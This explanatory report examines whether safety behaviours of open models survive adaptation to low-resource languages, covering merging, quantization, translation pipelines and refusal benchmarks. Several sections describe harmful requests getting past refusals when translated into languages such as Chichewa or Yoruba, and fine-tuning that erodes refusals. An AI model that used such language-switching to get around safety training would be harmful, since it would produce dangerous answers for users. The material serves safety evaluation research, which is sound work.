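# Do safety behaviors survive when open models are adapted to low-resource languages?

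## Background: open models, low-resource languages and the safety behaviors at stake

An open-weight model, or open model, is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and train further. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma are two well-known families. These models learn mostly from text in English and a few other widely written languages, so a team that wants a chatbot in Hausa, Chichewa or Javanese often trains an open model further for that language, a process usually called adaptation. A language is low-resource when little digital text exists to train on, however many people speak it.

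A released chat model has safety behaviors that its developer trained into it, such as refusing to explain how to poison someone. A team that adapts the model to a low-resource language such as Chichewa cannot assume that these behaviors work in that language or survive the extra training. The stakes are highest in medicine, where the people most likely to ask a chatbot for advice may have no doctor nearby to correct it.

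### How developers make a chat model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the tokens that actually followed more likely. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text and not much else. It may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. It does not reliably refuse any kind of request.

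Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model to answer requests. Developers collect example requests, pair each with a good answer, and continue training the model on those pairs. Some of the requests are harmful and are paired with a polite refusal. From these pairs the model learns to refuse, which means declining a request because it treats the request as harmful.

Preference training then teaches the model to favor some possible answers over others. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts those picks. The predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), which is 50% when the scores are equal and 88% when A scores two points higher. The developers then train the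 chat model to write answers that score high. They usually add a penalty for moving far from the fine-tuned version, because a model trained on the score alone tends to produce odd text that the reward model scores highly but people don't like. Constitutional AI, a variant developed by Anthropic, replaces many of the human picks with a model's judgments based on a written list of principles.

Most of what people call a model's safety comes from fine-tuning and preference training. Raters give low scores to instructions for making a bomb, and they may also give low scores to confident answers that have no basis or to casual reassurance for someone with chest pain. This training gives the model tendencies rather than separate rules, and those tendencies are stored in the same parameters as its knowledge of grammar and facts.

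The raters and the example pairs are mostly English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that developers designed most safety methods, and most of the tests for them, for English and other languages with plenty of data. The methods need large annotated datasets and a steady supply of human feedback, and most languages have neither. Some safety behavior still transfers between languages, because a multilingual model represents similar meanings in partly similar ways. A model that learns to refuse a request in English can therefore also refuse it in Swahili. But the review found this transfer unreliable, and several of the studies it covers attribute the failures to how little pretraining data the models had in their weaker languages. This makes sense, since a model that only partly understands a request is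 less likely to recognize it as dangerous.

### Refusal, confidence and referral

Safety benchmarks usually count refusals. For a medical chatbot, calibrated confidence and referral to care matter at least as much. A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Referral to care means telling a person to see a health worker, and how soon, when the problem requires it.

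Suppose a mother in rural Malawi writes in Chichewa that her two-year-old has felt hot since yesterday, and asks what she should do. A model that replies that it cannot give medical advice is not safe, because it wastes hours in which the child may need treatment. An evaluator who only counts refusals might still give it credit, since the reply contains nothing harmful. According to WHO's *World health statistics 2026*, malaria, pneumonia and diarrhoea caused almost half of all deaths in 2024 among children between one month and five years old. Fever is a common early sign of malaria and pneumonia.

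A useful answer would tell her to keep the child drinking, explain how to give paracetamol by weight, and say that a fever where malaria is common needs a prompt test. It would also tell her to leave for the clinic immediately if the child has convulsions, vomits everything, cannot drink or is hard to wake. A model can get nearly all of this right and still do harm by confidently stating one wrong dose, which is a failure of calibration. It can also fail at referral by giving sound advice on fluids but never mentioning the clinic. Referring too often is harmful too, because families sent on a half-day journey whenever a child has a runny nose lose a day's income and learn to ignore the advice.

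So a model can pass on one behavior and fail on another, and a refusal score reveals little about the other two. Lemofouet and colleagues define a safe model as one that avoids harmful content while remaining useful. They also cite a case that doesn't involve malicious users. In 2025, Inuwa-Dutse reported that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, recommended toxic local products in Hausa and presented them as safe for people. Refusal training is a poor defense here because the answer is harmful even when the question is innocent. These are only examples, though, and don't show how often such answers occur.

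### What "low-resource" means

*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) proposed the scale from 0 to 5 that researchers have long used to sort languages. For each language, Joshi, Santy and colleagues counted Wikipedia pages to measure raw text, and datasets in two large catalogs to measure labeled data (text that people have annotated for some task).

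| Class | What exists for the language | Example | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually no text or datasets | Dahalo | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some raw text, almost no labeled data | Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labeled datasets | Zulu | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | A strong web presence, too little labeled data | Indonesian | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Much raw text, less labeled data than class 5 | Vietnamese | 18 | 1.6 billion |
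| 5 | Plenty of both | English | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Classes 0 to 2 include about 98% of the languages counted and have 2.3 billion speakers. The classes are coarse. Swahili and Amharic are both in class 2, but in one test that Joshi and colleagues cite, a system matching English sentences with their translations erred 46% of the time for Swahili and 61% for Amharic.

The scale also predates the current kind of language model, and the amount of web text in many languages has changed a good deal since 2020. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft project whose name stands for "bring your own language", therefore groups languages by their word counts in FineWeb2, a cleaned collection of web pages in more than 1,000 languages. A language with up to 5 million words, about as many as fifty novels hold, is extreme-low-resource. The project's example is Inuktitut, an Inuit language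 of Canada. The low-resource tier runs from 5 million to 2 billion words and includes Chichewa and Māori. The mid-resource tier runs from 2 billion to 100 billion words, and models already have moderate to strong coverage of its languages. Anything above that is high-resource. EleutherAI's *Language Data Visualization*, a chart from a nonprofit research group, uses an estimate of 11.5 trillion words for English, more than 5,000 times the ceiling of the low-resource tier.

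The number of people who speak a language is a surprisingly poor predictor of how much text it has online. Icelandic has few speakers but a strong web presence, while Saraiki and Kituba have millions of speakers and hardly any text online. Zamir and colleagues call their boundaries indicative. Word counts also don't measure quality, and the team found formatting errors and incoherent passages even in the filtered collection.

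Both scales have a larger gap for safety, because they measure how much language data exists but not how much safety data does. A language can have a billion words of news and football commentary but no examples of a harmful request with a good refusal, or of a sick person's question with a good referral. Moving up a tier should help a model understand requests in that language, but it does not by itself train the model to respond to them appropriately.

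### Why adapt an open model at all

The strongest models are closed, meaning their owners run them on their own servers and sell access. Buying that access is far less work than doing any training, but most teams that adapt open models have several reasons to do so.

The best numbers are on language quality. Fewer than 4% of Malawians speak English, according to Zamir and colleagues, and existing models support Chichewa poorly. In their tests, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters averaged 36.9 out of 100 on a set of Chichewa benchmarks. After they adapted it (mainly by further training on Chichewa and English text, then blending the result with the original model), it averaged 50.9, slightly ahead of an unadapted Gemma nearly seven times as large. They also compared a 12-billion-parameter version with GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, on 1,000 reading questions. Another OpenAI model, acting as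 judge, chose GPT-4o's answer 50.9% of the time, which is effectively a tie.

That is a good result for a model of this size, but it calls for some caution. Most of the Chichewa benchmarks were machine-translated, and the judge may not know Chichewa well. Closed models have also improved a great deal since GPT-4o came out in 2024, so a team choosing today would have to repeat the comparison with a current one.

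Cost also affects the choice between closed and open models. Providers of closed models generally charge by the token, and the vocabularies that split text into tokens suit English best. A Chichewa sentence breaks into more tokens than its English equivalent, so it costs more and takes longer to process. Adapting an open model doesn't reduce the number of tokens unless the team also changes the vocabulary, but the team pays for hardware and electricity instead of for each message. For a free service with many users and a small grant, that difference can be reason enough to choose an open model. If the server would sit idle most of the day, though, a closed model can be cheaper.

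A small open model can run on a laptop in a clinic and keep working when the network fails, whereas a closed model needs a connection to its owner's servers. Not every adapted model is used offline, however. Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan organization, built UlizaLlama on Meta's Llama 3 to answer pregnant women's questions in Swahili by text message. The model runs on a server, and the women need only a phone signal. When Context, a news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, reported on the project in mid-2024, the service still sent pre-written replies. Jacaranda's director of technology hoped the model would be about 85% accurate to begin with. At that rate, roughly one answer in seven would be wrong, and the risk to the women would depend heavily on which answers those were and how confident they sounded.

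Governments tend to stress control over data as a reason to use open models. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patients' messages to a company abroad. Control also matters for the language data used to train a model. Nigeria announced in April 2024 that it would build a model for five of its languages from material that volunteers collect locally. Michael Michie, a Kenyan technology entrepreneur who spoke to Context, asked who owns a language and who profits from it, and said that African countries had no rules on consent or payment when developers gather such data. Using an open model does not settle those questions, but it lets a local institution hold the adapted model and gives that institution the responsibility for testing it.

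### Where doctors are few

Kenya, Nigeria and Malawi all belong to WHO's African Region, which has 3.1 doctors for every 10,000 people, compared with 9.5 in the South-East Asia Region and 40.0 in the European Region. The European Region also has more than five times as many nurses and midwives per person as the African Region. These regional averages use each country's latest figure between 2016 and 2024, and they probably overstate how many health workers are available in villages. Our World in Data notes about the same WHO statistics that health workers cluster in cities and that countries differ in whom they count as a doctor. Cuts in foreign aid have made the shortage worse. In a 2025 WHO survey of low- and lower-middle-income countries, 63% of those that replied reported effects on health workers' jobs, such as layoffs and unpaid salaries.

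Where doctors are scarce, a mediocre answer from a medical chatbot is more valuable, because the alternative may be no answer at all, but a confidently wrong answer is more dangerous, because nobody is at hand to catch the mistake. Scarcity also changes what counts as a good referral. "See your doctor" is sensible advice in Lisbon, but where the nearest doctor is a day away, the model has to direct people to the health post or community health worker and distinguish fevers that need urgent care from those that can wait until morning.

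### Two questions in one

Whether safety behaviors survive adaptation depends first on whether the original safety training ever took effect in the new language. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Chichewa before anyone has adapted it, there was no refusal in Chichewa for adaptation to remove. It also depends on whether further training damages the safety behaviors the model already had, in the new language or in English.

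An evaluator can answer the first question by giving the unadapted model the same requests in both languages, and the second by comparing the model before and after adaptation in the same language. A team that tests only its finished product, only in Chichewa, can find out that the product is unsafe but not why. The cause affects the fix, because missing safety training has to be added, while damaged training might be restored from the original model. The two effects can also work against each other, since adaptation may weaken refusals while teaching the model enough Chichewa to recognize for the first time what a user is asking.

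## How an open model is adapted to a language, and where safety training can be lost

A team that adapts an open model picks a starting model, trains it on text in the target language and fine-tunes it on example requests. The team may then blend this model with the original chat model, and has to compress it to run on cheap hardware. Each step can weaken the developer's safety training, and one common choice of starting model lacks that training.

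Zamir and colleagues published the full recipe for their Chichewa model and tested most of its components separately, so their work is a good example to follow from start to finish.

### Choosing a starting model

Developers often release an open model in two versions: the pretrained version (the base model), which has had no safety training, and the finished chat version. A team that starts from the chat version has working refusals, at least in English, but every later step can damage them. If the team starts from the pretrained version instead, it must either train refusals in or borrow them from the chat version afterwards. Zamir and colleagues started from the pretrained Gemma 3 and borrowed from Google's chat version at the end.

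The team chose Gemma based on a translation test. Each candidate model translated 1,250 English sentences on 25 subjects into Chichewa and back, and the team compared the results with the originals. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many word sequences two texts share. Gemma 3 scored 11.0, which is poor but well above the 3.3 for Qwen 3 and 3.1 for Llama 3.1.

The test requires few resources and no Chichewa dataset, but it measures only language ability. Two candidates that are equally good at Chichewa could respond very differently to a dangerous request. A team could check this now by giving the chat version of each candidate a few hundred harmful requests in the target language. The responses would also provide a baseline for comparison after adaptation.

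### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining trains a model further to predict the next word in raw text in the target language. The Chichewa run used about 433 million tokens in three equal parts: Chichewa web pages, English educational pages, and English educational pages translated into Chichewa with Microsoft's Azure Translator. The English part was included to help the model retain its English. Before training, OpenAI models rewrote the Chichewa web pages to fix grammar and formatting, with instructions to expand on the content and remove anything toxic or unsafe. The 4-billion-parameter model was then trained on the whole mixture four times.

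Most of the improvement came from training on unedited Chichewa pages. That alone raised Gemma's Chichewa average on the team's tests for base models from 39.95 to 48.77. Rewriting the pages raised the average to 49.44, adding the English text raised it to 49.60, and adding the translated text raised it to 51.82.

Continued pretraining on web text doesn't teach a model to refuse, because web pages rarely contain a harmful request followed by a refusal. Removing toxic pages makes abusive language less likely, but it doesn't add examples of refusals. If a team runs this step on a chat model, training updates the parameters over hundreds of millions of tokens, and nothing in the task preserves the model's existing refusal behavior.

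Training a model on a new language can unintentionally weaken its existing abilities. *AfriqueLLM* (2026), a project that continued pretraining several open models for African languages, reports scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test before and after. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters improved in Hausa, from 34.1 to 37.9, but declined in English, from 58.0 to 54.5. The 12-billion-parameter version fell from 78.1 to 70.6 in English and from 51.0 to 49.2 in Hausa, but improved in Yoruba and Oromo. The Chichewa model's English average barely changed, from 65.2 to 65.3, so such losses are avoidable. These scores measure only knowledge, however, and a model that retains its knowledge in English can still stop refusing harmful requests in English.

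### Supervised fine-tuning

After continued pretraining, the model was better at Chichewa but still could not hold a conversation. The team then fine-tuned it on 719,628 examples, about 438 million tokens. Nearly half were English conversations from the public SmolTalk2 collection, and nearly all the rest were machine translations of similar conversations into Chichewa. Only 688 examples, fewer than one in a thousand, came from people writing in Chichewa.

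For safety, it matters how many of those examples show an assistant refusing a harmful request or giving a sick person a sensible referral. The sources are general-purpose conversations and translation pairs, with no dedicated safety dataset, and the recipe has no preference training. Some refusals may be scattered through the conversations, but the team did not set out to teach them.

Translating an English safety dataset would clearly help but would leave gaps, because English examples reflect what English speakers ask about and where they live. A translated example might tell a Malawian parent to call 911, an American emergency number. A translated dataset is also unlikely to cover the poisonous local products that came up in Inuwa-Dutse's Hausa tests.

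Fine-tuning the chat version can instead weaken its existing refusals. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three chat models on four harmless tasks, including answering patients in the style of a doctor. For every model and task, the fine-tuned version complied with more harmful requests than the original did. They did not try multilingual tasks, but a later section covers how harmless training in another language affects refusals.

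### LoRA or full training

Full training updates every parameter, which takes a lot of memory. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the usual cheaper option. It leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction from two much smaller matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 64, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, so together they hold about 0.5 million numbers, or 3% as many as W. A higher rank allows a more complex correction but requires more numbers in B and A.

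Zamir and colleagues tried both LoRA and full training for the continued pretraining of their 4-billion-parameter Chichewa model. LoRA raised the average from 39.95 to 43.59 at rank 64 and to 49.60 at rank 512. Full training raised it to 51.82, so they used full training for all their models. English scores differed by less than a point between the methods. A team with a small budget would lose some Chichewa performance by using LoRA, but could still get most of the benefit at the higher ranks.

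LoRA does not protect safety training, even though it leaves the original weights unchanged. The model computes its answers with the sum of those weights and the correction, W + BA, and a small correction in the wrong place can be enough to suppress refusals. Farn and colleagues used LoRA in all their experiments. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025), a paper on protecting safety during fine-tuning, cites several earlier studies in which LoRA weakened safety. With LoRA, a team can easily recover the exact original model by switching the correction off, then run the same harmful requests on both versions.

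### Merging the language expert with the chat model

At this point Zamir and colleagues had a Chichewa expert with no trace of Google's safety training. They brought some of it back by merging, which means combining the weights of several models by arithmetic, with no further training:

M = G_PT + α(G_IT − G_PT) + β(E − G_PT)

G_PT is the pretrained Gemma, G_IT is Google's chat version, E is the Chichewa expert and M is the merged model. The difference G_IT − G_PT contains everything Google's fine-tuning and preference training changed, including the refusals, and E − G_PT contains everything the Chichewa training changed. The numbers α and β set how much of each difference goes into M. Because E was trained from G_PT, Google's safety training can enter M only through the α term.

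Take one invented weight that is 1.00 in the pretrained model, 1.50 in Google's chat model and 0.80 in the Chichewa expert. Google's training raised it by 0.50 and the Chichewa training lowered it by 0.20. Keep β at 0.6 and try two values of α:

- With α = 0.4, the merged weight is 1.00 + 0.4 × 0.50 − 0.6 × 0.20 = 1.08.
- With α = 1, it is 1.00 + 1 × 0.50 − 0.6 × 0.20 = 1.38.

At α = 0.4, only 0.20 of Google's 0.50 is restored, and the Chichewa training cancels more than half of that. Only testing can show how many of its former refusals the model still makes. The share need not be 40%, because behavior depends on billions of weights acting together and can survive a partial restoration or collapse suddenly below some level.

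The Chichewa models use α = 0.4 and β = 0.6. Because these add up to 1, the pretrained model drops out of the formula, and M is 40% Google's chat model and 60% Chichewa expert. The team tried eleven such blends and kept the one with the best average across Chichewa and English benchmarks, which cover knowledge, reasoning, translation and similar skills, but not safety.

Merging did little for the model's Chichewa. Its Chichewa average had already risen from 36.9 to 50.5 in the unmerged expert, and merging raised it only to 50.9. Merging mainly helped in English and other languages. On a test of following English instructions, Google's model scored 76.9, the expert 64.7 and the merged model 79.1.

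Merging also depends on the models starting from the same pretrained weights. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that two networks can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so averaging their weights one by one mixes unrelated parts. Models with a shared starting point keep their units in the same order. For two such models, the merged model's prediction error (loss) exceeds the mean of their losses by at most (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between their weights and L limits how sharply the loss can curve. A team therefore cannot transfer Llama's refusals to Gemma this way, and merging becomes riskier if a long training run moves the expert far from its starting weights. The bound covers only average prediction error, which could barely change even if the model lost many refusals.

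*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) used a simpler merge called a chat vector. Its developers trained a pretrained Qwen 3 further on Cantonese text, skipped fine-tuning, and added the whole difference between Qwen's chat and pretrained weights, equivalent to setting both α and β to 1. The method assumes that alignment and knowledge of a language are stored in separable parts of the weights. The merged 8-billion-parameter model scored about 3% higher than the official chat model, but a 30-billion-parameter one scored about 2.6% lower, mostly because its English knowledge got worse. So even for ordinary skills, the assumption seems to hold well enough in some models but not in others.

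### What the Chichewa team measured on safety

Zamir and colleagues ran three English tests of bias and toxicity on Google's chat model, the unmerged Chichewa expert and the merged model.

| English test | Size | Google's chat model | Chichewa expert | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, social bias (higher is better) | 4B | 59.3 | 48.7 | 54.3 |
| | 12B | 67.4 | 54.4 | 70.6 |
| ToxiGen, spotting hateful statements (higher is better) | 4B | 81.5 | 42.5 | 77.6 |
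| | 12B | 86.2 | 60.6 | 86.5 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, toxic continuations (lower is better) | 4B | 0.35 | 4.79 | 1.44 |
| | 12B | 0.21 | 4.26 | 0.85 |

The expert's scores show how much safety behavior is missing when a team starts from the pretrained version and adds no safety training of its own. Merging recovered most of it. On ToxiGen, with α at only 0.4, the smaller merged model regained 35 of the 39 points that separated the expert from Google's model. Merging recovered less on toxic continuations, where both merged models still scored about four times as high as Google's. The Māori models, which the team built the same way, followed nearly the same pattern.

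These results are encouraging, but all three tests are in English and none measures refusals. A model that avoids slurs and stereotypes can still explain how to poison someone. The closest thing to a safety test in Chichewa was a machine-translated set of questions that invite common false beliefs, on which the 4-billion-parameter model improved from 28.8 to 36.1. None of these tests shows whether the merged model refuses dangerous requests in Chichewa, or how often it does so compared with Google's original.

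The α term can restore only what Google trained into Gemma, so if Gemma's refusals were weak in Chichewa to begin with, restoring 40% of them would not add much. But the merged model's better Chichewa could help it recognize harmful requests. Zamir and colleagues write that merging is "unlikely to guarantee robust multilingual safety on its own" and call for safety datasets made with the communities that speak each language.

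Merging can also help a team that started from the chat version. Farn and colleagues averaged each fine-tuned model with its original, which often brought compliance with harmful requests close to the original model's level while keeping the new skill. A later section covers this and other repairs.

### Compression for cheap hardware

A finished model is often too large for the computer it has to run on. Quantization shrinks it by storing each weight with fewer bits. *Offline AI Modules* (2026), a guide to running African-language models without a network, lists a 3-billion-parameter model at about 6.0 GB with 16 bits per weight and about 1.9 GB in a common 4-bit format. The smaller file is the guide's default for the Raspberry Pi 5, a computer the size of a bank card.

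In the simplest method, the program divides the largest absolute value in a group of weights by 7 to get a step size, then rounds every weight in the group to a whole number of steps. If the largest weight is 1.40, the step is 0.20. The invented weight of 1.08 from the merged model is 5.4 steps, which rounds to 5, so the compressed model uses 1.00. That was the weight's value in the pretrained model, before further training by Google or the Chichewa team. The example shows that a rounding step can be larger than the weight changes a merge depends on. It doesn't prove that compression removes safety training, because across billions of weights such errors go in both directions and many cancel out.

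Compression often degrades a model more in low-resource languages than in English. *Calibrating Beyond English* (Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett, 2026) measured this using perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Plain 4-bit rounding of Llama 3.1 8B raised perplexity by 14% in English (from 7.3 to 8.3), 20% in Swahili and 42% in Hausa (from 11.0 to 15.7).

More elaborate methods run sample text, usually English, through the model to decide how to round. With GPTQ, one such method, English sample text left Hausa perplexity at 19.0, worse than plain rounding, while sample text from ten languages lowered it to 14.3. Using only Swahili text made results worse, even for Swahili, apparently because it was too narrow to exercise the whole model, so a mixture looks like the sensible default with GPTQ. A second method, AWQ, was much less sensitive to the choice of text. However,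 it gave lower perplexity in Hausa than the uncompressed model, which is a strange result for compression and makes comparisons across methods less certain.

Test scores show a similar gap, with exceptions. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, Soualhi (2026) compressed small Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models to 4 bits and tested them on ten-option exam questions in eight languages. The larger Gemma model's score fell from 65.5% to 61.2% in English, from 49.2% to 42.0% in Swahili and from 23.0% to 18.2% in Yoruba. But it lost more in Arabic than in Swahili or Yoruba, so scarce text doesn't fully explain the losses.

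Larger models may hold up better. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) compressed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and found that performance did not drop disproportionately in languages other than English. This result is more useful to a team with a server than to one with a Raspberry Pi. Milder compression is another option. *Alif* (2025), which adapted an 8-billion-parameter model to Urdu, found that 6-bit and 8-bit copies stayed close to the original, while perplexity rose at 4 bits and below.

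Automatic tests may also miss part of the damage from compression. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) found that a compressed 103-billion-parameter model scored an average of 1.7% lower in Japanese on automatic tests, but 16.0% lower when human raters judged its answers to realistic requests. The human ratings covered English, French, Spanish, Japanese and Korean, but no African language.

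There is less evidence on safety after compression. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested several compression methods in English, Korean and Arabic, and found that safety declined more outside English. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) found that 4-bit copies of small chat models can refuse either more or less than their originals, depending on the model and the format. Neither study tested safety in a low-resource language. Results from the full-size model may not carry over, so a team should run its safety tests on the compressed file it plans to distribute.

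### Translating instead of adapting

A team can also leave the chat model unchanged and put a translator in front of it. The translator turns the user's message into English, the model answers in English, and the translator translates the answer back into the user's language. Zamir and colleagues recommend this for languages with too little text to train on, and built a translator for Inuktitut to try it.

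The safety advantage is that the chat model's weights stay unchanged and the model receives the request in the language where its safety training is strongest. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined models' internal states as they processed harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In most combinations of model and language, less than 10% of the internal signal that accompanies refusal in English was present. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models often answer harmful requests in such languages even though their internal states distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. An accurate translation into English avoids both problems. It should also preserve the model's tendency in English to express doubt and refer people to medical care, although that care may not be available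 to them.

However, this route depends on the quality of the translator. On multiple-choice questions, the Inuktitut translator raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 14.6% and that of GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, by 11.5%, compared with asking the questions directly in Inuktitut. The models only had to pick an option, so the experiment did not test translation back into Inuktitut, which is the harder direction. The translator averaged 32.8 BLEU into English and 16.3 into Inuktitut, although BLEU scores for different languages are not strictly comparable.

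Translation quality also varies with the subject of the text. Most of the human-translated training text was 1.3 million sentence pairs from the records of Nunavut's legislature, with about 30,000 more from news articles and children's books. The translator scored 21.1 on legislative text and 12.3 on news when translating into Inuktitut. Both kinds of text are very different from a mother's description of a convulsion.

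Translation errors can be dangerous because the chat model can't control them. If the translator renders "hard to wake" as "sleeping well", the model will confidently give a correct answer to the wrong question. Nothing in the English text will indicate the error, and the mother will have no sign of it either. On the way back, the translator can drop the "not" from "do not give aspirin" after the reply has passed every safety check. If, for illustration, each direction preserved the critical detail 95% of the time, about one exchange in ten would lose it.

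Available translators for Chichewa vary widely in quality. In a round trip from English to Chichewa and back, Azure Translator scored 44.9 BLEU, Google Translate scored 42.4, and NLLB-200, an open translation model from Meta with 3.3 billion parameters, scored 18.3. These scores can overstate quality, because a translator loses no points for a mistake that it reverses on the way back to English. Azure Translator and Google Translate are also online services, so a clinic without a reliable connection would have to use something like NLLB-200 and fit it on the same small computer as the chat model.

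## Refusals in low-resource languages before adaptation, and how they are counted

Before adaptation, most open models refuse harmful requests less often in low-resource languages than in English. The drop ranges from a few percentage points to nearly all of their refusals. The measured gap also depends on what an evaluator counts as a refusal, because small models often respond to harmful requests in Yoruba or Amharic with text that neither refuses nor helps.

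### Refusal rates in unmodified models

The gap in refusals between low- and high-resource languages first drew attention in 2023. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a test from that year in which harmful requests got past GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time when translated into low-resource languages, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* measured refusals in three open chat models of a size that teams often adapt: Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Gemma 2 (9 billion). Each model received 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of the harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones. Gemma's refusal rate fell from 94.5% to 70.3%, Llama's from 83.5% to 32.5% and Qwen's from 85.6% to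 28.8%.

The harmless requests serve as a control. Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful requests in Swahili and only 1.0% of harmless ones, so its safety training clearly works there. Qwen's highest refusal rate for harmful requests in the six languages was 43.5%, in Yoruba, but it also refused 39.8% of harmless Yoruba requests, so most of its refusals in Yoruba had little to do with harm. An evaluator who sent only harmful requests would have ranked Yoruba as Qwen's safest low-resource language.

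Larger and newer models do better. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 open and closed models in English and six African languages. Some requests were translations of a standard English set, and others came from or referred to African settings. An AI judge labeled each answer as harmful, refused or deflected, where deflected means that the model neither refused nor did what the user asked. Switching from English to the African languages lowered the average refusal rate from 78.1% to 62.7%. On average, deflections replaced nearly all the lost refusals, rising from 6.1% to 20.1%, while harmful answers rose from 15.8% to 17.2%.

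The averages combine models with very different refusal rates. In the African languages, GPT-3.5 refused 17.8% of harmful requests, GPT-4o 60.7% and GPT-5.2 83.1%. Among open models, Llama 4 Maverick's refusal rate fell from 79.1% in English to 60.1% in the African languages, while Gemma 3 27B's rose from 64.8% to 75.5%. A team therefore needs the baseline for the exact model it plans to adapt, since the previous generation or a different family may behave differently.

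The open model DeepSeek 3.2 refused all 100 requests in English. When the same requests were translated directly into Chichewa, it refused 66, deflected 20 and gave harmful answers to 14. Llama 4 Maverick refused 92 in English and 55 in Chichewa, where it gave harmful answers to 29. So even large open models can refuse substantially less often in Chichewa than in English before anyone adapts them.

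A smaller test in *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) found a steeper drop in refusals. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed Google model, received 14 harmful requests in English and in each of four West African languages. It refused about 90% in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about 2 million speakers.

These results probably exaggerate the effect of language. The English requests were blunt, while those in other languages put the same intent in the form of history, fiction or local custom, so the wording changed along with the language. The scoring program searched for English refusal phrases and could count a refusal in Yoruba as compliance. It also treated any answer under 20 words as a likely refusal. With 14 requests, one answer changes a rate by about seven percentage points.

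Faruna's summary score for Igala also doesn't match its formula. The formula gives the share of English refusals that a model loses in another language, which for Igala is 1 − 35/90, or 0.61. The published score is 0.55, which is the English refusal rate minus the Igala rate (0.90 − 0.35).

### The refusal signal in hidden states

Refusal rates don't show why a model fails to refuse. It may not detect that a request is harmful, or it may detect the harm and answer anyway. Researchers have tried to distinguish these cases by examining hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes a request.

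*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* compared hidden states in English with those in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The team started from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a safe model should decline. Native speakers corrected a machine translation of each question to produce a literal version. They then produced a localized version by rewriting the question the way people in their community would ask it.

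The team then averaged the hidden states for harmful requests and subtracted the average for safe ones. In English, this difference is a vector r_en, which the paper calls the refusal direction. The same subtraction in another language gives a vector r_L. The share of the English signal that the other language retains is:

retained share = (r_L · r_en) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%

The retained share is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors multiplied by the ratio of their lengths. Suppose harmful requests in English move the average state 10 units along some direction. If harmful requests in Hausa move it 6 units, but only 1 unit along the English direction, the retained share is 10%.

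For the literal translations, the share was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in six of them. The exception was Llama 3.1 in Swahili, at 27.3%. Localized wording weakened the signal slightly in some combinations and strengthened it in others.

The literal and localized versions, by contrast, produced almost the same vector within each language, with cosines from 0.95 to 0.996. The paper takes this as a sign that the models represent the meaning of the requests but fail to connect it to refusal. The cosines are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because they compare two Hausa wordings rather than Hausa with English. Both vectors also come from subtracting the same average for safe requests, which tends to make them similar. The cosines show that a model processes the two wordings similarly, which could happen even if it misinterprets both.

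*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* provides stronger evidence that models can recognize harm without refusing. The study scored each request by how far the model's hidden state lay along a direction learned from high-resource languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had at least an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower overall.

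An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a model starts to refuse at a score of 5. In English, harmful requests average 8 and harmless ones 1. In Swahili, harmful requests average 4 and harmless ones 0. The scores still separate the two groups in Swahili, but most harmful requests score below 5, so the model doesn't refuse them. In the actual study, when the researchers raised the scores inside the model, it refused more harmful requests in low-resource languages, which suggests that the scores affect refusals.

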